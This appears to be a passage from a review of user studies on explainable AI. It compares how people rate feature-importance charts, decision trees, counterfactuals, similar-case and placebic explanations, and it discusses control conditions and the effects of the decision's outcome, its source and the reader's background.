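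Bauer and colleagues' legal analysis, like most writing on the subject, treats a feature-importance list and a counterfactual as different kinds of information. If a survey shows one as a chart and the other as a sentence, researchers can't tell whether users' ratings reflect the information or its presentation. To separate these effects, they have to show the same information both in words and in a chart.

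Silva and colleagues' experiment includes two pairs of explanations that present similar information as a sentence and as a table. In the first pair, the verbal explanation named the most relevant feature of the story in a sentence, and the feature-importance explanation listed a score for every feature in a table. The sentence scored 170 and the table 167, a negligible difference. In the second pair, the expert vote said that 85% of experts agreed on the answer, and the probability scores appeared in a table as 85%, 10%, 5% and 0%. Here the sentence scored 21 points higher, a significant difference.

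Silva and colleagues point out that both sentences scored higher despite leaving information out, which fits their view that simple explanations do best. But only the second difference is large enough to need explaining, and that pair differs in more than format. The table of probabilities doesn't show where its numbers come from, while the sentence mentions a panel of experts, so people may have been responding to the experts rather than to the format. The first pair is a better test of words against numbers, and using words made almost no difference in that pair.

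Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension and Trust*, separated content from format more deliberately. They gave members of the public and medical students explanations of predictions from QCancer, which estimates a patient's risk of cancer. They calculated feature importance with SHAP and with occlusion, a simpler method that removes one input at a time and records how much the result changes.

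The two methods often give similar lists. For Nina, taking away an input can mean replacing it with the reference applicant's value while leaving everything else alone. This is how her two lists would compare:

| Input | SHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | −17 | −18 |
| Income | −16 | −16 |
| Missed payment | −9 | −10 |

Occlusion is easier to put into words, because each number answers a plain question: how much higher would the score be if this one thing were different? The averaging behind a SHAP figure is awkward to explain in a sentence. (The occlusion figures have a drawback of their own, since they add up to −44 and the actual gap is −42.)

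Rago and colleagues showed people SHAP explanations as charts and occlusion explanations as either charts or text. Overall, people reported better comprehension and more trust with occlusion. But when the researchers accounted for format, only the text version of occlusion scored higher than the SHAP charts. The advantage probably came from the text, but if the researchers had compared only SHAP charts with occlusion text, they would have attributed it to the method.

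The same doubt applies to Silva and colleagues' counterfactual, which was also a sentence. It scored only 7 points higher than the verbal explanation, and the difference was not significant, so some of its success may come from being in plain English rather than from being counterfactual. To find out, researchers would have to show the same counterfactual as a sentence and as a chart.

### Why the rankings disagree

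A format's ranking depends heavily on the alternatives it is compared with. The medical students compared the tree with displays of weights and with a network shown without an explanation. Silva and colleagues tested it against sentences and examples. If they had left those out, the tree would have ranked second of the four remaining conditions, just behind feature importance, and their paper might have seemed to modestly favor trees.

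Competition can't be the whole reason, because the 2021 survey included the same five kinds of model as the medical study and its tree still fell behind linear regression. The medical tree only had to predict yes or no, while the other trees had to predict a quantity, such as a number of buns. A tree gives the same number to every case that reaches the same end point, so finer predictions need more end points. The 2021 researchers also let their trees grow as deep as the data allowed.

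Size matters a good deal when people are supposed to take in a display at a glance. Nina's tree has three tests and four endings. A tree six levels deep can have up to 64 endings, although each applicant still passes through at most six tests. Showing only Nina's own path would keep even a large tree readable, but it would hide how the bank treats everybody else. A small tree doesn't guarantee a good rating. Silva and colleagues' tree had only three checks and finished in the lower half, while the medical students gave much larger trees the highest marks for heart disease. A flow chart may be a more natural way to describe a diagnosis than to explain why a runner has hurt his knee.

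The studies also measured different things. "The presented explanations are good" is a broad statement, and people answering the 2021 questionnaire were told to consider both the decision logic and its result, so someone could give a clear tree a low rating because the prediction looked wrong. Bell and colleagues asked about understanding and confusion, the clinicians answered a question about trust, and Silva and colleagues' questionnaire combined clarity, usefulness and the ability to reproduce the agent's reasoning. A sentence about experts can rate well on one of these measures and poorly on another, as it did in Silva and colleagues' experiment.

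One format can present the output of many methods. *OpenHEXAI* (2024) introduces an open-source framework for evaluating explanations with users and tests four feature-importance methods on the German Credit Data, which the Carnegie Mellon study also used. Participants rated the statement "I am confident and comfortable using the system's predictions" from 1 to 5.

| Condition | German credit | Second dataset |
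|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.33 | 3.32 |
| LIME | 3.57 | 3.27 |
| SHAP | 3.35 | 3.23 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.60 | 3.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.00 | 3.27 |

LIME explains a decision by fitting a simple model to similar cases, while SmoothGrad and integrated gradients measure how sensitive the output is to changes in the inputs. On the credit data, the highest- and lowest-rated methods were 0.6 points apart, even though all four produce scores for the same inputs. On the second dataset, the gap shrank to 0.12, and integrated gradients matched LIME. Individual ratings varied by about a point around each average, so some of these differences are probably noise. Even so, a study that tests feature importance with a single method provides little evidence about the format as a whole.

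### Does any format win repeatedly?

Feature importance comes closest to being a consistent favorite. It finished first or joint first in the 2021 survey, the experiment with one neural network and the clinician study, in forms that ranged from SHAP charts to highlighted brain scans. But it was only fourth in the broadest comparison. In the two studies that also put feature importance into sentences, the sentences scored higher than the tables or SHAP charts, though the margin was trivial in Silva and colleagues' study. Similar cases were rated well, but only two studies included them. The decision tree came first only among medical students, and the counterfactual only in Silva and colleagues' questionnaire.

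| Comparison | Participants | Rated highest | Decision tree | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues, questionnaire | 286 online workers | Counterfactual | 6th of 8 | 1st of 8 |
| Herm and colleagues (2022), heart disease | 100 medical students | Decision tree | 1st of 5 | not included |
| Herm and colleagues (2022), brain scans | 101 medical students | Decision tree and random forest | joint 1st of 5 | not included |
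| Herm and colleagues (2022), one neural network | 98 people | Highlighted areas and similar cases | not included | 4th of 6 |
| Herm and colleagues (2021) | 165 people | Neural network with SHAP | joint 3rd of 6 | not included |
| Bell and colleagues, least confusing in education | 168 school workers | Random forest, overview only | 2nd of 4 | not included |
| Rago and colleagues | Members of the public and medical students | Occlusion as text | not included | not included |
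| Clinician study (2026), trust | Clinicians | Feature importance | not included | 2nd of 3 |

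## Is an explanation rated better than no explanation?

Ranking formats against each other doesn't show whether any of them is better than no explanation. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a guide to designing such experiments, calls a baseline without explanations especially important when it is unclear whether explanations affect what the researchers measure at all. But people in the no-explanation condition usually fill in the same questionnaire as everyone else, so the doubt about what they were rating in the Carnegie Mellon study applies much more widely.

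Suppose Nina reads only "We cannot offer you this loan" and then has to rate how satisfied she is with the bank's explanation. She might rate the decision, which she dislikes, or the bank's system, which she has to imagine. She might also mark the bank down for giving no reason.

The wording of a question affects whether people who receive no explanation rate the algorithm or the lack of an explanation. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) had 30 people plan meals with a nutrition app, which told ten of them nothing about how its algorithm worked. The questionnaire still asked those ten whether the app's explanations had made the algorithm more understandable. Nine disagreed, in effect rating the lack of an explanation, and one agreed even though the app had given none. When the same ten people rated their trust in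 the algorithm, half chose the neutral midpoint, perhaps because they had little information to judge it by.

Some of an explanation's apparent advantage can therefore come from the questionnaire. The no-explanation group will probably score low on statements about the explanation but may score quite well on statements about the system. In Silva and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the agent's suggestions averaged more than 5 out of 7 on statements such as "I understood the agent's reasoning". They saw no reasoning, but they had read the stories and could see that most of the answers made sense.

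### Explanations that raised ratings

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested explanations written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave 128 people seven charts from different AI systems, including one showing which inputs mattered most for credit risk. Everyone saw each chart twice, once alone and once with the explanation. Average agreement with "I understand how the model works" was 3.61 out of 5 for the charts alone and 3.96 with the explanations. Trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings went up for all seven charts, and an earlier round with 63 people and an older language model produced similar gains.

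Neither figure measures comprehension, because participants didn't have to answer any questions about a chart. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text may create an illusion of understanding. They also found that people whose reported understanding rose tended to report more trust, and in their analysis the rise in reported understanding accounts for nearly all the gain in trust. However, participants rated a single statement for each measure after looking at the same chart, so a good overall impression could have raised both ratings.

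The researchers had also told the language model to mention relevant improvements in accuracy. For example, the text beside a picture of a faulty circuit board said that such pictures had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. That is a good reason to trust the tool, but it doesn't explain why the system rejected this board. The circuit board example had the largest gain in reported understanding and one of the two largest gains in trust.

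The baseline in this study was a chart, which is already an explanation. The results suggest that people like having sentences next to a chart, but don't show how either would compare with no explanation.

Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, included a group without explanations. In their first experiment, 80 students played patients who consulted an invented diagnostic system, MediBot, over six simulated weeks. MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause of their symptoms, and changed its diagnosis to coeliac disease when the symptoms did not improve. One group received a weekly chart of the probable diagnoses with a written justification. Another read an introduction to how MediBot generally worked, including a warning that its first diagnosis could be wrong. The control group received neither.

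The weekly justifications raised ratings mainly around the time MediBot changed its diagnosis. The global explanation in the introduction made no difference to the weekly ratings, even though it had described this kind of mistake. But at the end, both groups with explanations agreed more strongly than the control group that they understood why MediBot had changed its diagnosis. Measuring only satisfaction would have missed this benefit of the global explanation.

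The second experiment, with 113 students, compared no explanation, written reasons alone, written reasons with charts, and written reasons with similar past cases. While MediBot was revising its diagnosis, the groups that saw charts or cases were more satisfied than those that got text alone or no explanation. Text alone did not score significantly higher than no explanation on any of the six ratings, which included trust and perceived accuracy. By the end, when the patients had the right diagnosis, none of the groups differed.

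MediBot's control group also had to rate the sufficiency and completeness of explanations it had never received. In the first two weeks of the second experiment, its ratings did not differ significantly from those of students who had received explanations. The control students were presumably rating the diagnosis or the conversation, and at that point they had no complaint about either.

Ratings improved when Truss and colleagues added text to charts, and when Alam and Mueller added charts to text. Both results could be explained by people liking the combination, or liking more material. They don't support a general preference for words or pictures.

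The largest gains come from a very small study. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, had people review loan applications with recommendations from an AI system. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.51 with basic feature importance, 3.87 with a more detailed contextual explanation and 4.22 when people could question the system interactively. But the study had only 15 participants, and each saw one kind of explanation, so the groups averaged fewer than four people. In a group of four, one person answering 5 instead of 3 raises the average by half a point, nearly the difference between no explanation and the basic one. The paper is also inconsistent about whether participants reviewed five or fifteen loan applications per system. Interactive explanations may well increase trust more than the other formats, but this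 study can't establish that they do.

### Explanations that made little difference

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that explanations increased trust in about half of the papers that compared them with no explanation or with randomly generated ones. The effect on reported understanding was more consistent. An explanation can be good without increasing trust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) discusses the possibility that an explanation exposes a problem users would otherwise have missed, in which case they should trust the system less.

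The largest experiment in this group found almost no effect. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, had 750 people in the United Kingdom watch a video of a medical chatbot questioning a patient and reaching a diagnosis. The diagnosis was either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rare and more serious disease that also causes head pain. The chatbot then gave one of three explanations or none:

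- the symptoms that had led to the diagnosis
- the number of people with the same symptoms who had received this diagnosis (8,217)
- a counterfactual, such as "If you didn't feel sick I'd have suggested you have a tension headache"

For migraine, the type of explanation made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.65; the usual threshold is below 0.05). For temporal arteritis, p was 0.09, which Woodcock and colleagues describe as marginally significant. People's faith in the explanation and their comprehension of it did not differ significantly between explanation types for either disease. The study had just over 90 people for each combination of disease and explanation, so it could have missed a small effect.

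The researchers suspect that even the no-explanation group felt it had received an explanation, because everyone had watched a video of about three minutes in which the chatbot asked about symptoms and described the disease. The experiment therefore tested how much one more sentence adds to a long, informative conversation, and it may not add much. None of the explanations ruled out the other diseases people had in mind, either, and 59 of the 195 people who left comments feared that the chatbot had overlooked something more serious.

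#### How much information does it take?

A loan refusal without an explanation gives people less information than a conversation with a chatbot. In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) analysed 397 responses from people who read about a rejected home loan. Each group received all the information the previous group had, plus something more. All the explanations were text.

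Participants rated the system from 1 to 5 on trustworthiness and on informational fairness, meaning whether it gave people adequate information about the decision and how it was made. The last column shows how many participants felt they still lacked information for judging whether the procedure was fair.

| What participants read | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness | Lacked information |
|---|---|---|---|
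| The refusal | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| Also the factors considered and the applicant's details | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| Also a ranking of the factors by importance | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| Also three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

More information raised both ratings, but listing the factors alone did not raise either significantly. Nina would learn from such a list that the bank had looked at her income and debts, but not which of them had counted against her. Participants who saw only the list often asked how the system used the factors and why it considered them at all. Adding the ranking raised both ratings significantly above those for the bare refusal.

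The first step is hard to interpret because it both added the list and revealed that an automated system had made the decision. Only people who read the refusal alone were not told about the system. If some participants disliked being judged by a machine, learning this could have cancelled out a benefit from the list. A baseline that mentioned the automated system would have avoided the problem.

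The rise in informational fairness is also unsurprising, since people who get more information are likely to say so. The effect on trust is less predictable, and Schoeffer and colleagues used a statistical model to split it into two parts. More information made people feel better informed, which raised their trust (0.37 × 0.78 ≈ 0.29 on the model's scale). But among people who felt equally well informed, more information slightly lowered trust (−0.09), leaving a total effect of about 0.20.

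Participants' comments suggest a reason for the negative result. The listed factors included gender, marital status and education, which many people thought were irrelevant to someone's ability to repay a loan, or morally wrong to consider. Some felt better when the ranking showed that gender mattered least. People who read only the refusal saw none of these factors, so their trust score of about 3 may have been higher than the system deserved.

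### Reasons without content

An explanation may be rated clearly better than no explanation for reasons that have little to do with its content. In an experiment published in 1978 by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the researcher had only five pages, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if the researcher added "because I'm in a rush", and 93% if the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copier.

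Researchers call an explanation placebic if it has the form of a reason but adds no information, just as a placebo pill looks like medicine but contains no active ingredient. Nina's bank could write, "We refused your application because our system found that it did not meet our criteria." This sounds more like an explanation than "We cannot offer you this loan", but she would learn nothing she could use or dispute.

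Eiband and colleagues designed a nutrition app to test whether the copier result also applies to algorithms. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones and ten saw real ones. The placebic explanation for requesting the user's age, weight and height was "because the algorithm takes them into account", while the real one was that the algorithm would use them to calculate figures such as a minimum calorie intake. Participants chose meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch.

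| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The placebic group suggests that most of the rise from two trusting users to ten came from being given any reason at all. Without that group, the rise would have looked like strong evidence for explaining the algorithm. The groups are tiny, though, and all the participants had a background in IT. The placebic text also had some content, a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result.

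A larger experiment, reported in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), had less dramatic results. In it, 189 people practised choosing the best age to start drawing a US Social Security pension. After each practice case, everyone saw the correct answer. One group also read a placebic comment, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". Another group read a usable reason, for instance that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. The third group got no comment.

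Both groups that had received comments were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that wrote them. But in a test without help, people who had read usable reasons missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years after placebic comments and 2.87 after none. The satisfaction rating therefore did not show which comments had taught people something. Two of the rating's three statements were about enjoying the agent, so it may have measured the agent's charm more than the quality of the explanations.

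Shymanski and colleagues did not ask the no-explanation group about the agent, because the questions would have made no sense without explanations. All three groups did rate how well the practice had prepared them, and neither the group with placebic comments nor the group with usable ones gave significantly higher ratings than the group with none. The idea that people prefer any explanation to none did not hold here, perhaps because the correct answers already gave everyone useful feedback.

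The placebo effect may also depend on who gives the reason. Shymanski and colleagues describe a study by Bingjie Liu in which placebic explanations increased trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when they thought they came from a machine. In another study they describe, placebic explanations made human moderators, but not AI moderators, seem less biased. Yet a third found that placebic explanations made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier. The stakes probably matter as well. Langer and colleagues found that people accepted uninformative reasons more readily for small favours, and Eiband and colleagues deliberately chose a low-risk app. A loan refusal has higher stakes, so Nina may read her letter more critically than someone waiting to use a copier.

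#### What an empty control can't show

When a study has only an empty control, the gain it reports combines the effect of receiving any reason with the effect of what that reason says. Eiband and colleagues therefore recommend a placebic baseline, alone or alongside the empty one. With all three groups, researchers can separate the two effects:

real − none = (placebic − none) + (real − placebic)

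Only the last term depends on content, and most of the experiments above can't estimate it. Truss and colleagues' texts began by describing what the AI system did and what kind of chart was shown, much of which people had already read in the chart-only condition. A control text of the same length that didn't interpret the chart would show how much the interpretation added. Silva and colleagues' counterfactual explanation, which did better than no explanation, would need the same kind of control.

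A no-explanation control is still useful for some questions. A bank that wants to know whether giving a reason will improve its ratings only has to compare ratings with and without one. A placebo effect also can't easily account for a format that scores lower than no explanation, as the decision tree did among successful applicants in the Carnegie Mellon study. Placebo effects are less of a problem when researchers compare two formats that both look like reasons, because both should benefit.

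A fair placebo has to look as sensible as the explanation it replaces, so each format needs its own. A placebic sentence is fairly easy to write, but it's less clear what a placebic chart would look like. For a decision tree, it might be a single test of whether the applicant meets the bank's criteria. Random highlighting on a picture would not work, because people can see that it makes no sense. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 60-person study by Nourani and colleagues in which meaningless explanations made it harder for people to judge how well a system performed. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found in *My, my, how can I resist you?* that fewer people followed an AI's predictions about Eurovision songs when they came with false explanations.

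## How do the outcome, the person and the kind of decision change the ratings?

Nina's opinion of her bank's letter depends not only on its format but also on the bank's refusal, her need for a car and whether she knows what a neural network is. Several experiments have varied circumstances like these while keeping the explanation the same, and they show how much ratings can change as a result.

### Winning and losing

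People who got the loan in the Carnegie Mellon study rated every explanation more positively, but the release gives no figures. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) measured the same kind of effect using an outcome their participants actually wanted. They told workers on Mechanical Turk that the site was testing an algorithm for awarding its Masters qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. The workers read about the algorithm, submitted their IDs so that it could assess their records, and learned whether they had passed. In fact there was no algorithm. The researchers passed or failed people at random and told them so at the end.

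Among the 579 people in the analysis, failing lowered the average fairness rating by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. Half of the participants also saw a table in which the algorithm made mistakes about 2.6% of men and 10.7% of women, with similar gaps by age and race. The other half saw nearly equal error rates. Seeing the unequal rates lowered fairness ratings by 0.40 points, less than half the effect of failing.

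Disappointment can't fully explain why failing lowered people's ratings, because it lowered them whether people had expected to pass or to fail. The lowest ratings came from people who expected to fail and did. Wang and colleagues suspect that these people already had little faith in algorithms. Their low ratings don't fit neatly with Kizilcec's study of essay grades, in which a result that matched people's expectations seemed to protect their trust.

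Wang and colleagues told some participants that the organisation published the algorithm's features, optimisation process and accuracy, and told others that it published nothing. This made no significant difference to the ratings overall, though the unequal error rates lowered them more when the organisation was open. This was a weak test of whether an explanation affects ratings as much as the outcome does, because nobody learned why they had passed or failed.

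*A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021), a pilot for the home-loan experiment in the previous section, offers a better comparison. Its 58 participants saw the factors behind a refusal alone, with a ranking, or with a ranking and three counterfactuals. On five-point scales, the version with the ranking and counterfactuals scored 0.63 points higher than the factors alone for the fairness of the procedure and 0.91 points higher for trustworthiness. The larger 2022 experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues found a trustworthiness gain of only 0.41 points for the same additions, so the pilot probably overstated the effect.

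The scales differ in length, so the last column of this table gives each change as a share of its scale's full range.

| What changed | Rating | Change in points | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing instead of passing | Fairness, 1 to 7 | −1.04 | 17% |
| Unequal error rates instead of equal ones | Fairness, 1 to 7 | −0.40 | 7% |
| Published details instead of none | Fairness, 1 to 7 | −0.15 (not significant) | 3% |
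| Ranking and counterfactuals added to a list of factors (pilot) | Fairness of the procedure, 1 to 5 | +0.63 | 16% |
| The same additions (2022 experiment) | Trustworthiness, 1 to 5 | +0.41 | 10% |

Comparisons between studies with different participants and questions are rough, but an unfavorable decision seems to lower perceived fairness about as much as a much fuller explanation can raise it. Differences between formats are often smaller than either effect, as the gap between the counterfactual and the decision tree was in Silva and colleagues' experiment.

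This matters to any company that compares formats using feedback from real customers. Suppose Nina's bank explains its decisions in sentences at a branch that approves 80% of applications and in charts at a branch that approves 50%. If the formats are equally good and a refusal lowers a rating by 1.04 points, the sentences will still be rated about 0.3 points higher on average. Wang and colleagues warn that anyone who judges an algorithm's fairness by user feedback has to allow for this bias.

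### Does the outcome change which format people prefer?

Ramon and colleagues found that a favorable decision changes how much people like counterfactual explanations relative to other formats. They used choice-based conjoint analysis, a marketing method for measuring how much each feature adds to a product's appeal. Participants repeatedly choose between two products that differ in several ways at once, instead of rating them.

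Suppose Nina has to choose between a letter with a counterfactual that mentions six facts and a letter with a ranking of three facts. If she picks the ranking, she may prefer rankings, or she may prefer short letters. The next question pairs a three-fact counterfactual with a six-fact ranking. If she picks the ranking again, the format is the more likely reason. After many people have made many such choices, a statistical model gives each feature a score, known as a part-worth, and adds up the scores to predict which letter people will choose.

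Say the part-worths are +0.5 for a ranking, −0.5 for a counterfactual, +0.2 for six facts and −0.2 for three. The first pair of letters then scores −0.3 for the counterfactual and +0.3 for the ranking, and the predicted chance that someone picks the ranking is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)) ≈ 65%.

In the second pair, the ranking has both the better format and the better length. The difference grows to 1.4 and the chance to about 80%.

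Ramon and colleagues varied the format of the explanations, the number of facts (three or six), and whether the facts were specific or general. One type of ranking listed only the factors that supported the decision, and another also listed the factors against it. In the first study, 216 people chose between explanations for online advertisements and for refused loans. In the larger second study, each person chose between explanations for only one of four decisions (approving or refusing a loan for a laptop or a house).

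The percentages below are calculated from the published part-worths. They show how often a typical respondent would pick the counterfactual over each type of ranking if everything else were the same.

| Decision | Counterfactual chosen over a one-sided ranking | Counterfactual chosen over a two-sided ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted advertisement | 23% | 47% |
| Loan refused (first study) | 54% | 56% |
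| Laptop loan approved | 28% | 14% |
| Mortgage approved | 20% | 17% |
| Laptop loan refused | 45% | 43% |

Counterfactuals were clearly unpopular after an approval. After a refusal they were about as popular as the rankings, with no significant differences between formats, and the same was true of refused mortgages. Ramon and colleagues had predicted this pattern from psychological research suggesting that people find it easier to think about why something happened than about why it might not have. A counterfactual describes how an approved applicant could have lost the loan, or how a refused applicant could get one.

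The result is limited because participants chose on behalf of a fictional person, though the researchers expected participants' own tastes to influence their answers. The formats also differed in layout, wording and the use of numbers, so people who rejected a counterfactual may have disliked its double negatives (being told what would *not* have led to approval) more than the idea behind it. Even so, the study gives a good reason not to generalise from refusals to approvals, or vice versa.

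### The same explanation for different decisions

People also preferred specific facts to general ones in explanations of loan decisions, but for advertisements they preferred a category such as "sports websites" to the names of individual sites. Ramon and colleagues suggest that people think more concretely late in a purchase, when they have applied for a loan, than early on, when they are seeing an advertisement. A simpler possibility is that a list of the sites someone has visited feels intrusive, while a borrower has knowingly given the bank the facts in the letter.

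Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’* (2018), compared a wider range of decisions. Their cases involved loans, promotions at work, car insurance prices, frozen bank accounts and passengers bumped from overbooked flights. Every case ended badly for the person concerned. The researchers wrote four kinds of explanation, all as text so that pictures would not influence the results:

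- feature importance, with plus and minus signs to show how strongly each fact counted
- a counterfactual, such as the amount of night driving that would have earned the cheapest insurance
- a similar case from the past and how it turned out
- a demographic explanation, giving the share of people of the same age, sex or habits who had qualified

Participants rated their agreement with five statements, including whether they understood the process, whether it was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome. In the first experiment, 19 people thought aloud in a laboratory while they judged 15 cases. They almost always judged the airline cases so unfair that an explanation could not change their ratings, so the researchers dropped those cases from the later experiments.

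In the second experiment, 325 people each saw 12 cases, either with one kind of explanation throughout or with none. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to most of the ratings. The exceptions were whether the system had considered appropriate factors and, in the loan cases, how fair the process was, though the fairness result was only just significant (p = 0.046). The published comparisons cover only the four kinds of explanation, so they don't show whether any of them did better than no explanation.

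The third experiment showed each of 65 people all four kinds of explanation. They read about someone whom four lenders or four insurers had turned down, each with a different kind of explanation. This time, the kind of explanation affected ratings of the process and the factors for both loans and insurance. For loans, it also affected whether people thought the outcome was deserved. Explanations based on similar cases got the lowest ratings, and the difference was most consistent when they were compared with counterfactuals.

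About 65 people rated each kind of explanation in both online experiments, so a shortage of participants is probably not why the second found only weak effects. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who read the same kind of explanation 12 times stop noticing it and attend to the facts of each case instead. Seeing four kinds side by side draws attention to how they differ. A borrower who applies to several banks might compare letters this way. Nina has only one letter, so the second experiment's weak effects are the better guide for her, although she wouldn't have read 11 similar letters first.

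The low ratings for similar cases are surprising, because they were among the best-rated formats in Silva and colleagues' everyday stories and Herm and colleagues' brain scans. Those studies asked mainly how good or clear the explanations were, while Binns and colleagues asked about justice. The decisions also differ. An earlier scan that looks like this one is useful evidence about a tumour, but many people think it is unfair to charge Sarah more because an earlier customer who drove like her had an accident. One participant objected that a colleague's bad performance didn't mean the next employee would perform badly too.

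Decision trees may also suit medical decisions. The medical students preferred them, and 22 clinicians diagnosing lung disease in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026) found them the least mentally demanding of the formats they tried.

Counterfactuals had an advantage in the laboratory because they told people what they could change. One participant was content with a loan refusal because the letter said how much more income, or how much smaller a loan, would have been enough for approval. Another complained that the percentage of women with frozen accounts "gives you nothing". Counterfactuals lose this advantage when the suggested change is unrealistic or the decision depended on something outside the person's control.

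#### Who made the decision?

Several participants in Binns and colleagues' laboratory study disliked the idea of a machine deciding at all. One remarked sarcastically that an automated decision about promotion "really makes you feel like a valued employee". If this dislike affects how people rate explanations, they should rate the same explanation lower when it comes from a computer than when it comes from a person.

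Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations*, tested this for loans and found the reverse. They analysed 196 responses from people who read about a refused home loan. Half learned that an automated system had made the decision, and half that a human had. Both groups then saw the same factors, ranking and counterfactuals. Informational fairness averaged 3.68 out of 5 for the system and 3.47 for the human. Trustworthiness ratings did not differ significantly.

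Neither group received more information than the other, so the gap must come from what people believed about the source. Many participants who commented thought a computer is fair because it applies the same criteria to everybody. The explanations may also have suited a computer better. A loan officer sounds rather like a machine when ranking 11 factors by importance and saying that another applicant's income of $800 a month would have changed the decision, and participants may have wondered what the officer was leaving out.

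People who got thorough explanations in this study showed no dislike of automation, so it is less likely that such dislike hid a benefit from the list of factors in the 2022 loan experiment. But the finding may not extend to promotions. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier work by Lee in which people thought automated decisions were less fair when a task seemed to need human skills.

### What readers bring with them

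Only the half of participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about AI preferred the automated system. They rated it higher than the human on both informational fairness and trustworthiness, while the less knowledgeable half showed no significant difference on either measure. The researchers tested each half separately, which doesn't establish that the two halves differ. But other results also suggest that people who know more about the technology rate it higher. In the pilot, people who knew more about AI gave higher ratings for trustworthiness (a correlation of 0.48) and for both kinds of fairness. In the study by Wang and colleagues, participants with low computer literacy rated the algorithm 0.29 points less fair than the others did.

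Participants in the two 2021 loan studies were about 25 or 26 years old on average, and many were students. If people who are comfortable with computers rate explanations higher, a bank's own applicants would probably give lower ratings than these participants did.

#### Gender and education

Wang and colleagues also found that failing lowered women's ratings by 0.56 points more than men's, and lowered the ratings of people without a bachelor's degree by 1.14 points more than those of people with a postgraduate degree. These figures need some caution because the analysis looked at 22 such combinations of personal traits with the result or the error rates. Three were significant, and about one would be expected to seem so by chance alone. Only 70 participants had a postgraduate degree. The difference by education is more convincing than the difference by gender because it passed a stricter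 threshold.

Reeder, Jensen and Ball (2023), in *Evaluating Explainable AI (XAI) in Terms of User Gender and Educational Background*, asked whether these traits affect which explanation format people choose. They had 30 men and 30 women imagine being Steve, a user of a site that recommends biscuit recipes. Half of each group had a background in science or technology. Each of 25 recipes came with a simple text, a more technical text about how the system had chosen it, and a word cloud (a picture of the most common words in reviews). After each recipe, participants chose the explanation that most increased their trust and the one that most helped them understand.

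Overall, people chose the simple text most often for trust (46% of answers) and the technical text most often for understanding (44%). The word cloud got 3% and 8%. The groups differed mainly in how often they chose the technical text:

| Group | Technical text chosen for trust | Technical text chosen for understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Women, non-technical | 42% | 46% |
| Women, technical | 27% | 49% |
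| Men, non-technical | 31% | 31% |
| Men, technical | 35% | 49% |

The evidence is weak for Reeder and colleagues' conclusion that preferences depend on gender and background together. Each group had only 15 people, and the statistical test treated every answer as if it came from a different person, so a few participants who tended to answer the same way could produce an apparent group difference. The published tables also contain 1,654 answers to each question, although 60 people and 25 recipes allow for only 1,500. The finding that participants rejected word clouds is more believable because it appears in all four groups, and a cloud of words such as "chewy" and "butter" doesn't show why the system picked a recipe for Steve.

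#### Expectations and goals

A reader's expectations about a particular case may matter more than gender or education. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Context on Users’ Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, put the reasoning of decision trees into sentences. The basic version followed the path through the tree, and another version also addressed a reason the reader might have expected a different outcome. In one example, a nursery gives a place to a child who already has good childcare. Most such children go on the waiting list, so the explanation begins with that fact and then adds that children with good childcare almost always get priority if their health is average and their parents' employment is challenging.

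Nina might welcome something similar. If most people with only one missed payment get their loans, a bare list of her three answers would puzzle her. The letter could say that her payment record usually leads to approval, but not for people who owe more than €10,000 and earn less than €40,000.

Participants generally rated explanations that addressed expectations at least as highly as basic ones, and found them especially valuable when the prediction differed from what they had expected. An explanation that helps a surprised reader may add little for someone who expected the result. A survey that averages ratings from both groups will understate how much the explanation helps surprised readers.

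In a second study, Maruf and colleagues gave people the goal of understanding, changing or keeping a decision tree's prediction of a person's risk of heart disease. After a basic explanation, participants chose follow-up questions and rated the answers. Their choices varied enough with the goal for the researchers to recommend tailoring explanations to it. However, the most popular question for every goal was which changes would lead to a particular different prediction. People found the answer most useful for changing the prediction, but they also rated it well for the other goals.

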